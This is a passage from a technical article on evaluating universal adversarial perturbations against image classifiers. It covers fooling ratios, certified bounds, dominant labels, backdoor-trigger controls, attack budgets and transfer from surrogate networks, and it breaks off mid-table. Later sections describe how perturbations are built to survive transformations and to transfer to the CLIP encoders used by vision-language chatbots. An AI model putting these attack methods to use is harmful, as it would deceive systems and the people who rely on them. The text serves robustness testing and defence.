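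These certificates are based on the number of correct labels, but the fooling ratio measures how often the attack changes the network's label. A tester could bound the fooling ratio directly by running the same calculation with the network's labels for the clean pictures in place of the correct ones. This makes little difference when the network makes few mistakes on clean pictures.

### From a sample to all pictures

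A certificate for 100 pictures doesn't automatically apply to others. Zeng and colleagues extend it to the whole distribution from which the pictures came, at the cost of a margin for chance. Let c be the certified accuracy on n randomly drawn pictures. For any allowed v, the network's accuracy on the whole distribution is then at least c − t, with probability at least 1 − q, where t solves:

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/q)

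The correction doesn't have to be larger just because there are many possible perturbations. The perturbation that does the most damage across the whole distribution doesn't depend on which pictures the tester draws. The certificate already covers that perturbation on the sample, so the correction only has to allow for the chance that the sample is easier than the distribution.

For 90% confidence, t is about 11.5 percentage points with 100 pictures and 3.5 with 1,000. In one MNIST example with 1,000 pictures and a budget of 6/255, Zeng and colleagues certified an accuracy above 84.73% for the whole distribution. The formula implies that the certified accuracy on those 1,000 pictures must have been about 88.2%.

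### Tighter joint bounds

Zeng and colleagues find the linear bounds for each picture separately and consider the pictures together only in the final search. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, also adjusts the bounds for the pictures together. If the input to a rectifier could be positive or negative, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on its output. RACoon sets these slopes to help prove that no single v fools every picture in a group.

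To do this, it takes a weighted average of the pictures' margins. If the average is positive for every allowed v, at least one margin must be positive, so v can't fool them all. In the example with two pictures, equal weights give:

½(2v + 1) + ½(−2v + 1) = 1

The two effects of v cancel, and the average is positive whatever the attacker does. RACoon adjusts the weights and slopes together by gradient descent. Trying every group would take too long, so it sets aside the pictures it can certify individually, then works on small groups of the remaining pictures that came closest to being certified.

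Banerjee and Singh compared three verifiers on the same networks. The table shows certified accuracy under universal perturbations, averaged over ten random draws of 20 MNIST or 10 CIFAR-10 pictures each. MNIST budgets use a 0-to-1 scale, so 0.08 is about 20/255. Interval training and COLT are both forms of certified training. Interval training keeps simple upper and lower limits on the network's outputs tight.

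| Network | Budget | Pictures separately | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary training | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, small, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary training | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial training | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small, interval training | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
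| CIFAR-10, medium, interval training | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |

RACoon, which took less than 12 seconds per group of pictures, gained up to 22 points over Zeng and colleagues' method and up to 25 over the separate method. The networks were the same, so the gains came entirely from better proofs. An upper bound on vulnerability therefore depends on the verifier, just as a lower bound depends on the attack.

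### When the two limits are far apart

Zeng and colleagues also attacked networks that they had tried to certify, using DF-UAP, Cosine-UAP and AT-UAP at a budget of 16/255. On a normally trained network, the strongest of the three attacks left accuracy at 98.6%, but the verifier certified only 0.3%, so the true worst-case accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures. On a network with interval training, accuracy under attack was also 98.6%, but certified accuracy was 95.7%, which narrowed the range to about three points.

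The paper labels these as CIFAR-10 results, but the networks' clean accuracies of about 99% are much more typical of MNIST. Either way, the attacks give nearly the same results on both networks, but the certificates differ by 95 points. A low certificate may mean that a network is fragile, or only that it is hard to analyse.

The same caution applies to comparisons between defences. In this test, certified accuracy was 30.7% with per-instance adversarial training and 29.0% with universal adversarial training, but it varied between runs by more than this 1.7-point difference. At a budget of 80/255, networks with universal adversarial training could have the higher certified accuracy.

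### Training for a certificate

Xu and Singh call their certified training method CITRUS. The theorem behind it makes precise how perturbations that fool at least k pictures limit the universal loss. Let E(k) be the average loss when the attacker may choose the worst such perturbation for each picture, and let K be the number of pictures that the worst universal perturbation fools. Then:

highest average loss from one shared perturbation ≤ E(K) ≤ E(K − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1)

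The worst universal perturbation is one of the choices allowed in E(K), so E(K) can't be lower than the universal loss. The rest of the chain holds because a smaller k allows more perturbations. At k = 1, the attacker may use any perturbation that fools at least one picture, so the bound is similar to the one in per-instance training.

Setting k = K would give the tightest bound in the chain, but finding K is impractical. Even at k = 2, the value CITRUS uses, calculating the bound exactly takes a lot of computation, so the method only bounds the loss in a small box around each perturbation it takes from another picture in the batch. These boxes don't cover every allowed perturbation, so training doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a separate verifier has to certify it afterward.

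On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, CITRUS reached a certified universal accuracy of 39.88%, compared with 1.51% for a class-by-class version of universal adversarial training and 0.87% for Shafahi and colleagues' original version. Xu and Singh list 39.88% for CITRUS in their results table but give 35.62% in their introduction. Elsewhere, they report 35.62% as the network's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet.

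The 1.51% means that the verifier could guarantee very little about the other network, not that a universal attack would fool it on almost every picture. CITRUS trains with the same kind of bounds that verifiers use, which probably gives it an advantage in this test. It is also much less accurate on clean pictures, classifying 63.1% correctly, compared with 94.9% for class-by-class universal training.

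Compared with per-instance certified training, CITRUS mainly improved clean accuracy. At the same budget, SABR, a per-instance method, had a slightly higher certified universal accuracy, 41.57%, but labelled only 52.4% of clean pictures correctly. CITRUS had the best certified universal accuracy in three of the five settings Xu and Singh tested.

The pictures were certified in sets of five, as if the attacker could choose a new perturbation for each set. The guarantee therefore also holds against a single perturbation for the whole test set, but it may understate the model's robustness to that weaker attack.

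Certificates are sometimes tight enough to be useful. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, CITRUS had a clean accuracy of 99.27% and a certified universal accuracy of 98.41%. For that network, dataset and budget, any universal attack therefore has a fooling ratio of at most 2.3%, even if it corrects every picture the network originally mislabelled.

### Towards larger networks

More recent verifiers try to tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases, an approach known as branch and bound. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) applies it to universal perturbations. If a proof fails because the bounds are too loose, the verifier can pick one rectifier and consider its positive and negative inputs separately. The rectifier is exactly linear in each case, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. The proof must cover every case, and the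 number of cases can grow very quickly.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on the difference between a neuron's values for two inputs, instead of on its value for one input. This solved more of the 817 problems tested than splitting on individual neurons. The problems, which involve aircraft collision avoidance, digits, small photographs and traffic signs, test whether similar inputs always give similar outputs. The results therefore don't bound a fooling ratio, though the technique might help with universal perturbations too. The paper describes relational verification as "much underexplored".

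Banerjee and Singh say that RACoon, like other deterministic verifiers, does not scale to networks trained on datasets as large as ImageNet. Randomized smoothing gives probabilistic guarantees, but only for a modified classifier that takes more computation to run. So neither approach gives a useful upper bound for the standard VGG-16 and ResNet-152 at the usual budget of 10. The worst-case fooling ratio of ResNet-152 could be anywhere from 92.9% to 100%.

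## What does counting changed labels hide?

Even a network's exact worst-case fooling ratio measures only the share of its labels that a perturbation can change. It doesn't show whether the original labels were correct or what replaced them. Lee and colleagues compared attacks by fooling ratio in 2025, so this omission affects recent results too.

### Three results from one test

Suppose a model labels 700 of 1,000 pictures correctly. A tester adds the same perturbation to all of them and counts what happens to the labels:

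| Label before | Label after | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 640 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 140 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 140 |

The perturbation changes 800 labels, so the fooling ratio is 80%. The model then labels 80 pictures correctly, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 8%, a loss of 62 points. The perturbation makes the model mislabel 640 of the 700 pictures it first labelled correctly, so the attack success rate over those pictures is 91%.

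The fooling ratio is 18 points higher than the accuracy loss for two reasons. Changes from one wrong label to another account for 14 points, because they raise the ratio without affecting accuracy. The 20 accidental corrections account for the other 4, because each one both raises the ratio and reduces the accuracy loss. Accuracy loss can therefore never exceed the fooling ratio, but it can be much smaller. For a model that starts with 700 correct answers, a fooling ratio of 80% could mean a loss of anywhere from 20 to 70 points. A tester who has the correct labels can publish all five counts with no extra work, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

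### A perfect score for a useless model

A model that outputs "dog" for every picture has a fooling ratio of 0%, the best possible score, because no perturbation can change its answer. Real defences can move a model some way in this direction. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) tested several filters as defences for GoogLeNet in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, the paper that describes GD-UAP. One was median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It cut the fooling ratio of the 2017 algorithm from 78.5% to 37.0%, but it also cut accuracy on clean pictures from 69.7% to 51.8%, a loss that the fooling ratio does not measure.

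Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu consider it an advantage that the fooling ratio ignores correct labels, because this lets a tester measure a model's stability separately from its accuracy. That is reasonable if the tester reports both.

Accuracy loss has the same weakness, since the model that always outputs "dog" loses nothing either. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 in four ways and attacked each version with a universal perturbation at a budget of 8/255:

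| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 20.9% | 74.0 |
| Adversarial, per-instance (PGD) | 83.8% | 82.6% | 1.2 |
| Adversarial, one universal perturbation | 93.7% | 88.5% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per class | 93.6% | 93.0% | 0.6 |

Benz and colleagues call the PGD-trained network the least robust of the three defended ones because it has the lowest accuracy under attack. But the attack lowers its accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.2 for the network trained on one universal perturbation, so the attack causes few of its mistakes. Accuracy under attack matters more when choosing a network to deploy, while the drop in accuracy is more useful for studying how sensitive a network is to perturbations.

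### When most pictures get the same label

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues graphed how the perturbation changed GoogLeNet's labels, drawing an arrow from one label to another if most pictures of the first class moved to the second label. The graph split into separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows pointed to a single label, which they called dominant. The algorithm only pushed each picture across a nearby boundary, without aiming for these labels. The researchers suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) reports that under a universal attack GoogLeNet used only 17% of its 1,000 labels across all 50,000 validation pictures.

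Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured this concentration for a stronger attack. Their method searches for a perturbation that makes the activations in the last hidden layer as unlike those for the clean picture as possible. The table shows the fooling ratio and the share of perturbed pictures that received the most common label or one of the three most common:

| Network | Fooling ratio | Most common label | Three most common |
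|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.77% | 35.18% | 53.66% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.23% | 51.24% | 82.77% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.53% | 82.15% | 83.71% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.59% | 86.42% | 91.51% |
| VGG-16 | 98.45% | 93.32% | 95.43% |

AlexNet and VGG-16 have almost the same fooling ratio, but VGG-16 labels 93% of the perturbed pictures "brain coral", which anyone watching its output would soon notice. AlexNet's mistakes are more varied and would be harder to spot. The result for ResNet-152 also raises the lower bound on that network's worst-case fooling ratio from DM-UAP's 92.9% to 95.6%, provided both tests used the same copy of the network.

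On all nine networks Ye and colleagues tested, the most common label was also the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. They link this to neural collapse, a tendency of well-trained networks to produce nearly identical activations in the last hidden layer for all pictures of a class. A perturbation that fools the network on one picture is then likely to fool it on others of the same class. In support, they found that building the perturbation from one picture per class instead of 50 lowered the fooling ratio by less than a percentage point on each of six networks.

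The effect may begin before the last layer. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at successive layers. Adding a universal perturbation to a picture lowered the entropy towards its value for the perturbation alone, which suggests that the perturbation's features already outweigh the picture's in earlier layers. But these perturbations were targeted, meaning they were designed to push every picture towards one label.

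A targeted attack can also have a high fooling ratio while failing to give most pictures the target label. Ye and colleagues ran DF-UAP on VGG-16 with several target labels. With class 1 as the target, the fooling ratio was 93.9%, and 82.3% of pictures received the target label. With class 600, the fooling ratio was 92.4%, but only 24.3% of pictures received the target label.

### The number of classes sets a ceiling

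The limits described earlier for linear models also apply to any model whose labels all collapse into one. If the model assigns its K labels equally often to clean pictures, then after the collapse:

fooling ratio = 1 − 1/K

If a universal attack makes a model give every image the same label, the output no longer contains any information about the image. A fooling ratio of 50% on a two-class detector can therefore mean as complete a failure as 90% on a ten-class model.

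Comparisons of accuracy loss need a similar correction, because a network reduced to chance would still score 10% on CIFAR-10 but only 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In Benz and colleagues' tests, a universal perturbation cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 by 74.0 points on CIFAR-10 and by 69.9 points, from 76.5% to 6.6%, on CIFAR-100. The loss was larger in points on CIFAR-10, but it was 87% of the drop to chance there, compared with 93% on CIFAR-100.

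When some classes are more common than others, the fooling ratio depends heavily on which label the perturbation produces most often. Imagine a perfect classifier of medical scans, 90% of which show healthy patients. A perturbation that makes it label every scan "healthy" has a fooling ratio of 10%, although the classifier now misses every sick patient. A perturbation that makes it label every scan "diseased" has a ratio of 90%, but it is less dangerous because the clinic would probably notice within a day.

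### Which classes does the attack spare?

Benz and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for each class. On CIFAR-10, the universal perturbation lowered the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on every class except "bird". On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed high for many classes. The researchers had expected some imbalance, because universal perturbations contain features of a particular class.

The most likely explanation for the birds is that "bird" was the dominant label. In that case the network still labels birds correctly, but it also labels many other things "bird", so the label is no longer reliable. If accuracy on birds was close to 100%, an overall accuracy of 20.9% means that the other nine classes averaged only about 12%.

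Birds were still vulnerable to other universal perturbations. When Benz and colleagues built a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to about 10% or less on all ten classes. They write that an attacker couldn't use such perturbations in practice, because the attacker doesn't know an input's true class at the time of the attack. That is true of someone who perturbs a stream of unseen pictures, but someone who submits their own picture knows what it shows.

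Differences between classes can be large on ImageNet too. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an average fooling ratio of 46% on VGG-16, but the ratio was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. If every class had a true ratio of 46%, the standard error with the usual 50 validation pictures per class would be about 7 points. Fewer than one class in a thousand would then fall below 20% or above 80% by chance, so the classes differ in how easy they are to attack.

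Training against universal perturbations doesn't remove these differences. After ordinary universal adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network was still relatively inaccurate on attacked images of birds, cats, deer and dogs. Training with one perturbation per class raised accuracy on these classes considerably but left a similar pattern of differences between classes.

### How wrong is the new label?

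The fooling ratio counts a change from one dog breed to another the same as a change from a dog to a lorry. This matters on ImageNet, where about 12% of the classes are dogs. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu proposed measures that count only the more serious changes and tested them on 10,000 correctly classified pictures and four networks.

One of their measures counts an attack as successful only if the original label falls out of the network's top K labels. With K = 1, this is the ordinary fooling ratio. DeepFool, the per-instance attack, almost always only swapped the top two labels and never pushed the original label below third place. They combined the results for many values of K into a single score, which is higher when an attack pushes the original label further down. DeepFool scored 0.02 on every network, the 2017 universal attack scored 0.28 to 0.40, and PGD scored 0.68 to 0.83.

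Another measure uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. A change counts only if the similarity between the labels before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.7. Universal attacks generally did well on this measure because a dominant label is unrelated to most of the pictures that receive it.

Things with unrelated labels can still look alike to a network, as brain coral and jackfruit do. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu therefore also measured visual similarity by comparing the weights that the network's last layer uses for each label. ResNet-152 made the fewest serious errors of the four networks when they were judged by meaning, but the most when they were judged by visual similarity.

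Universal attacks don't always cause serious errors. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) examines label changes on VOC2012, which has 20 object classes. The changes tended to stay within a category, such as between cats and dogs, although some labels were still dominant.

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, propose two measures based on ranks. One is the new label's old rank, meaning how highly the network ranked the winning label before the attack. The other is the old label's new rank. If a network first ranks "beagle" 1st and "lorry" 400th, and an attack moves "lorry" to 1st and "beagle" to 30th, the two values are 400 and 30. Larger numbers mean more damage. They tested the measures on per-instance attacks, with these averages for VGG-16 at a budget of 4:

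| Attack | Fooling ratio | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, away from the current label | 99.9% | 57 | 308 |
| PGD, margin loss | 99.9% | 6 | 29 |
| PGD, towards the least likely label | 93.8% | 540 | 218 |
| FDA, their own attack | 97.8% | 433 | 455 |

The first two attacks have the same fooling ratio, but the margin loss mostly replaces the original label with one the model already ranked close behind it. FDA changes fewer labels than either attack but does more damage by both measures of rank. These averages include only pictures whose labels the attack changed, so a tester still has to report the fooling ratio. Without it, an attack that changed very few labels, but changed them drastically, would look strong.

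The same measures would work for universal attacks. If a perturbation gave nearly every picture the same unrelated label, and that label's rank on the clean pictures was spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, the new label's average rank before the attack would be about 500.

### Outputs that aren't single labels

Some networks label every pixel or estimate the distance to each point in a scene. A fooling ratio for them needs a rule for how much change counts, just as a test of a chatbot needs a rule for which answers count as failures. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu define a generalized fooling rate that can use any agreement score M with a range from 0 to R:

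generalized fooling rate = (R − M(output with v, output without v)) / R

If M is 1 when two labels match and 0 otherwise, the average over pictures is the ordinary fooling ratio. For maps that label each pixel, the measure is mean intersection over union. This divides the area that both maps assign to a class by the area that at least one assigns to it, then averages the result over all classes.

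On a segmentation network called FCN-Alex, the strongest universal perturbation tested had a generalized fooling rate of 89.6% and lowered the network's score against the correct maps from 46.2% to 8.0%. Random noise had a rate of 14.3% but lowered the score only to 45.7%, presumably because it corrected some mistakes while causing others. A perturbation can therefore have a generalized fooling rate of 14% and do almost no harm.

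Their tests of a depth-estimation network on driving scenes compared a perturbation built with noise and one built with real pictures, and two measures ranked them in opposite order. The generalized fooling rate, with agreement measured by the share of pixels within a set tolerance, was 47.6% for the noise-based perturbation and 24.3% for the picture-based one. But the picture-based perturbation raised the root mean square error (the typical size of the network's errors) from 5.5 to 11.0, while the noise-based one raised it only to 9.1.

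The picture-based perturbation affected fewer pixels but changed their depths much more, and it often made the network miss nearby objects completely. That is probably worse for a driver than many small errors. The generalized rate can't use the root mean square error directly, because that error has no upper limit to serve as R.

### Is it the perturbation or the model?

Random noise alone changed about 8% to 13% of labels in Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu's tests, so a fooling ratio means little without a random-noise result to compare it with. Some defences add randomness to the way a model processes its input. Some labels may then change without any perturbation, so the tester should also run the clean pictures through such a model twice.

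Another control is to test the perturbation on a model that nobody has tampered with, which matters most in research on backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by altering a model so that it outputs a chosen label when a certain pattern, the trigger, is added to the input. The trigger should have little effect on a clean model. If it works there too, it is a universal perturbation, and the backdoor may contribute little to its effect.

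Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, ran this check on ADBA, an earlier attack designed to survive distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They also tested a trigger of their own, which they had designed to have little effect on clean models. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 ImageNet classes. The success rates below are for ResNet-34 teachers and count pictures from all classes except the target:

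| Trigger and dataset | Success on clean model | Success on backdoored model | Backdoored model's accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 73.8% |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.2% | 90.1% | 27.3% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 99.97% | 88.0% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.8% | 99.9% | 71.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger had a success rate of 97.6% on the backdoored model, only about three percentage points higher than on the clean model. A tester who tried only the backdoored model would have credited the backdoor with the full 97.6%.

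On ImageNet-50, the backdoored model's 90% success rate mostly reflected its collapse towards one label rather than the trigger's effect. The trigger had almost no effect on the clean model, but the backdoored model's accuracy on clean pictures was only 27.3%, compared with 74.1% for the clean model. Wang and Zhao also found that the trigger increased the share of pictures given the target label by only 17.6 points, so the backdoored model must have given that label to roughly 70% of pictures even without the trigger.

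Wang and Zhao suspected the same problem in SCAR, an attack whose trigger is supposed to do nothing in the teacher and become active in the student. In a simplified version of SCAR, more than half of the attacks on students succeeded only at budgets of 24/255 and above. At 24/255, the trigger raised the share of target labels on a clean teacher by 88 percentage points. When they substituted their own weak trigger, success on the students fell to about 2%. They concluded that SCAR hides the effect of a universal perturbation in the teacher, and that the effect returns in the student. This is less certain for the original attack, because they tested a simplified version. They also had to write their own version of ADBA, whose code isn't public.

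The same check can help someone who measures the fooling ratio of a downloaded model. A high ratio could come from a natural weakness or from a backdoor that the search found. The tester can train a new model of the same design from scratch on trusted data and try the same perturbation on it. If the perturbation still works, the weakness probably isn't a backdoor. If it fails, tampering is possible but not proven, because a universal perturbation can also depend on the weights of the copy used to build it.

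## Which test conditions distort the comparison?

A perturbation can work on one copy of a network and fail on another, so a fooling ratio can depend heavily on how the test is set up. Even for the same tested model, the ratio can change with the budget, the processing of the pictures, and the network and pictures that researchers used to build the perturbation. A standard per-instance test usually has a different budget and doesn't need a set of pictures for building perturbations, so these conditions can also distort a comparison between universal and per-instance tests.

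### Unequal budgets

The ImageNet test on RobustBench allows a pixel change of 4/255, while most universal tests allow 10/255 and some newer ones allow 12/255. According to Shafahi and colleagues, per-instance defences aim at smaller changes because researchers could not train ImageNet networks to resist per-instance attacks with the large pixel changes common in universal tests.

On the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, per-instance attacks at 4/255 cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.5% to zero. Ye and colleagues' universal perturbation for ResNet-50 had a fooling ratio of 96.2%, but its budget was 10/255, two and a half times as large. These results therefore can't establish that an attacker loses almost nothing by using one perturbation for every picture, because neither was measured with a universal attack at 4/255.

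A tester can avoid this problem by running both attacks at several budgets. The table gives invented success rates for two models, counted over the same pictures:

| Model and attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 6 | Budget 8 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, per-instance | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A, universal | 10% | 30% | 58% | 79% | 90% |
| B, per-instance | 16% | 32% | 50% | 67% | 81% |
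| B, universal | 3% | 6% | 10% | 16% | 22% |

With the usual budgets, 10 for the universal attack and 4 for the per-instance one, the gap between the two attacks is 10 points on both models. At a shared budget of 4, the gap is 70 points on model A and 26 on model B. At a shared budget of 10, it is 10 points on A and 59 on B. So even when both attacks have the same budget, the size of that budget can change which model has the larger gap. On model A, the per-instance attack already fools every picture at a budget of 4, so at larger budgets the gap only measures how far the universal attack is from doing the same.

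The curves also show how much more budget an attacker needs to use one perturbation for every picture instead of a separate one for each. To fool model A on half the pictures, the universal attack needs a budget of about 5.4, while the per-instance attack needs less than 2. For model B, the universal attack needs more than 10 and the per-instance attack needs 6.

The tester should search for a new perturbation at each budget. Shrinking a perturbation made for a budget of 10 gives a valid one for a budget of 4, but probably not the best one. Shafahi and colleagues' method uses 50,000 image-gradients per search, so five budgets would take 250,000. If the measured fooling ratio falls as the budget grows, the search at the larger budget has missed a better perturbation.

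### Shifts, rotations and compression

An ordinary universal test adds the perturbation, exactly as the search produced it, to each picture. In practice, a sticker on a lens may sit at a slight angle, and software may resize, compress or brighten a picture. A small shift in the perturbation can brighten a spot where the network was sensitive to darkening.

Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much this matters. They built perturbations for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, from 2,000 pictures and tested them on 1,000 others. Their ℓ2 budget was 100, a value based on the 2017 experiment and adjusted for the network's own pixel scale. They then applied 738 random transformations to each perturbation before adding it to the pictures. The number comes from a standard bound on sampling error:

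n ≥ ln(2/q) / (2t²)

With t and q both 0.05, n is 738. Testing 738 random transformations is enough to estimate what share of them leave a perturbation effective, with 95% confidence and an error of at most 5 percentage points.

Without any transformation, the perturbation from the 2017 algorithm had a fooling ratio of 95.5%. The table shows what happened after the transformations, and compares it with a perturbation that Xu and Singh trained to survive them:

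| Transformation of the perturbation | Standard: average fooling ratio | Standard: share of copies with a ratio above 60% | Robust: average fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 2 pixels | 52.6% | 35.9% | 85.4% |
| Scaling of up to 5%, rotation of up to 5°, contrast and brightness | 44.9% | 22.3% | 82.2% |
| Rotation of up to 20° | 16.3% | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| Small shifts, scaling, shearing and lighting changes, with rotation of up to 10° | 13.6% | 0.0% | 75.3% |

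A shift of at most two pixels lowered the standard perturbation's fooling ratio by 43 percentage points. With larger rotations, the ratio was not far above the 8% to 13% that Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu measured for random noise, though they used different networks and a different perturbation budget.

Xu and Singh's main results use the share of copies that fool more than 60% of pictures, which they call robust success. A reader could mistake the robust success of 0.0% for a fooling ratio of zero. The measure also exaggerates small differences near that threshold, because a perturbation whose copies all fool 59% of pictures would score 0%, and one whose copies all fool 61% would score 100%.

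The remedy is to include the transformations in the search:

maximize the average over τ and x of L(x + τ(v), y), subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ ξ

Here τ is a random transformation and y is the label the network gives the clean picture. The simplest version, gradient descent on this average, raised the fooling ratio under the hardest set of transformations from 13.6% to 64.8%. Xu and Singh's full method keeps improving v on each batch until it fools the network on a large enough share of transformed copies. It reached 75.3% but took 118 minutes instead of 32. Its perturbation was slightly weaker without transformations, at 91.3%, so a tester who reported only the ordinary fooling ratio would have ranked the more practical attack lower.

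Attackers may not know which transformations a perturbation will undergo. A perturbation that Xu and Singh trained to survive fog had a robust success of 95.2% under fog but only 3.9% under JPEG compression. Training on random mixtures of basic changes in colour, position and frequency gave 78.8% under fog and 73.3% under JPEG, although the training included neither.

These tests were digital and transformed only the perturbation. This suits a sticker or a transmitted signal, but an app that compresses an upload also changes the picture, which may change some labels even without the attack. A tester should therefore compress each picture with and without v and compare the two labels. If compression alone changes 60 labels out of 1,000, a comparison with the labels of the uncompressed pictures could wrongly attribute some of those changes to the attack.

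Preprocessing can affect benchmark rankings too. RobustBench also ranks models on pictures with ordinary corruptions such as fog or blur. Croce and colleagues found that their code was resizing and cropping these pictures unnecessarily, and removing that step reversed the order of the top two models. In a universal test, the tester should apply the deployed model's resizing and cropping both when building v and when running the per-instance attack.

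### Perturbations built on another model

When a tester builds v on a surrogate, the fooling ratio depends on both networks, because the pattern works only if the target responds to the same features as the surrogate. The table shows how the same perturbations affected two targets in the 2017 experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues:

| Network used to build v | Fooling ratio on VGG-16 | Fooling ratio on GoogLeNet |
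|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 50.5% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 47.7% |

VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were almost equally vulnerable when the researchers attacked each network directly. With the perturbation computed on VGG-19, GoogLeNet looks 20 points more robust than VGG-16, but with each of the other three surrogates, VGG-16 looks more robust. VGG-19 is essentially VGG-16 with three more layers, so VGG-16's 73.5% fooling ratio under the VGG-19 perturbation partly reflects how similar those two networks are.

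A surrogate that works well with one attack may work less well with another. The next table shows fooling ratios on ResNet-152 in 2017 and in the 2022 tests by Li and colleagues, who built perturbations with and without real pictures:

| Network used to build v | 2017 | 2022, with pictures | 2022, without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 itself | 84.0% | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 47.2% | 37.0% |
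| VGG-19 | 58.0% | 43.5% | 42.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5% | 54.5% | 43.0% |
| AlexNet | Not tested | 33.4% | 43.6% |

VGG-16 was the best surrogate in 2017, and GoogLeNet was the best in 2022. The newer attack was stronger on ResNet-152 itself, but its VGG-16 perturbation had a fooling ratio 16 points lower when transferred. Some of this difference may come from different copies of the networks. Still, a high white-box fooling ratio doesn't guarantee good transfer.

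Li and colleagues' AlexNet perturbation transferred better when they built it without pictures. The version built with pictures seems more likely to have adapted too closely to AlexNet than to those pictures, because it also fooled AlexNet on 97.0% of the validation pictures, which were not used to build it. Li and colleagues suggest instead that it overfitted its training data.

The fooling ratio that a surrogate's perturbation achieves on the target is still a lower bound on the target's worst-case ratio, provided the perturbation is within the budget. Without white-box access, the tester can try perturbations from several surrogates and use the highest ratio for each target. Publishing the ratios for every surrogate and target also helps readers see whether a target is robust or just unlike the surrogates.

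Another option is to build the perturbation on the target itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, argue that transfer weakens universal attacks, and they propose a search that needs only the target's top label. At each step, the search chooses a diagonal stripe of pixels in one colour channel, tries adding it to v and subtracting it, and keeps the version that fools more pictures. It also carries over part of its earlier changes and rescales v to a fixed ℓ2 length.

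Wu and colleagues report better results than with the 2017 algorithm or Khrulkov and Oseledets' method. Their method needs many queries, because each step requires labels for every picture used to build the attack, under both versions. With 100 pictures and 1,000 steps, that makes 200,000 queries. Their limit on length also differs from the usual ℓ∞ budget, so a tester would have to change the rescaling step before comparing results.

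### Transfer to vision-language models

The CLIP method trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. The image network, or encoder, can then classify a picture by finding the closest phrase, such as "an image of a dog". Many chatbots that accept pictures use a CLIP encoder. Developers have published dozens of these encoders, so an attacker has many surrogates to choose from.

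Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used up to 64 encoders to build one perturbation at a budget of 12/255. The search adjusts the perturbation to maximise the difference between an encoder's outputs for the clean and attacked pictures. At each step it uses only a few encoders, favouring those that the perturbation disturbs least and those it has rarely used.

They then tested v on nine other encoders and eight sets of pictures. Their "attack success rate" is the relative loss of accuracy rather than a fooling ratio, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The average rate was 48.4% with a single surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64.

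Most of the improvement over a single surrogate seems to come from having a varied pool of encoders, since the average was still 66.9% when Huang and colleagues chose encoders at random from the pool of 16. They credit the gain mainly to the measure that guides the choice.

They also tested earlier attacks on the same nine encoders. AdvCLIP, which is meant for attackers who have the original version of the target encoder, caused an average loss of only about 3%. A tester who used only AdvCLIP would have concluded that the encoders were almost immune.

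The perturbation from the pool of 64 also made complete vision-language models worse at describing pictures, although the search never used their language parts. The table gives the relative loss of caption quality, measured by similarity to human captions, on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

| Model | Image encoder | Loss of caption quality |
|---|---|---|
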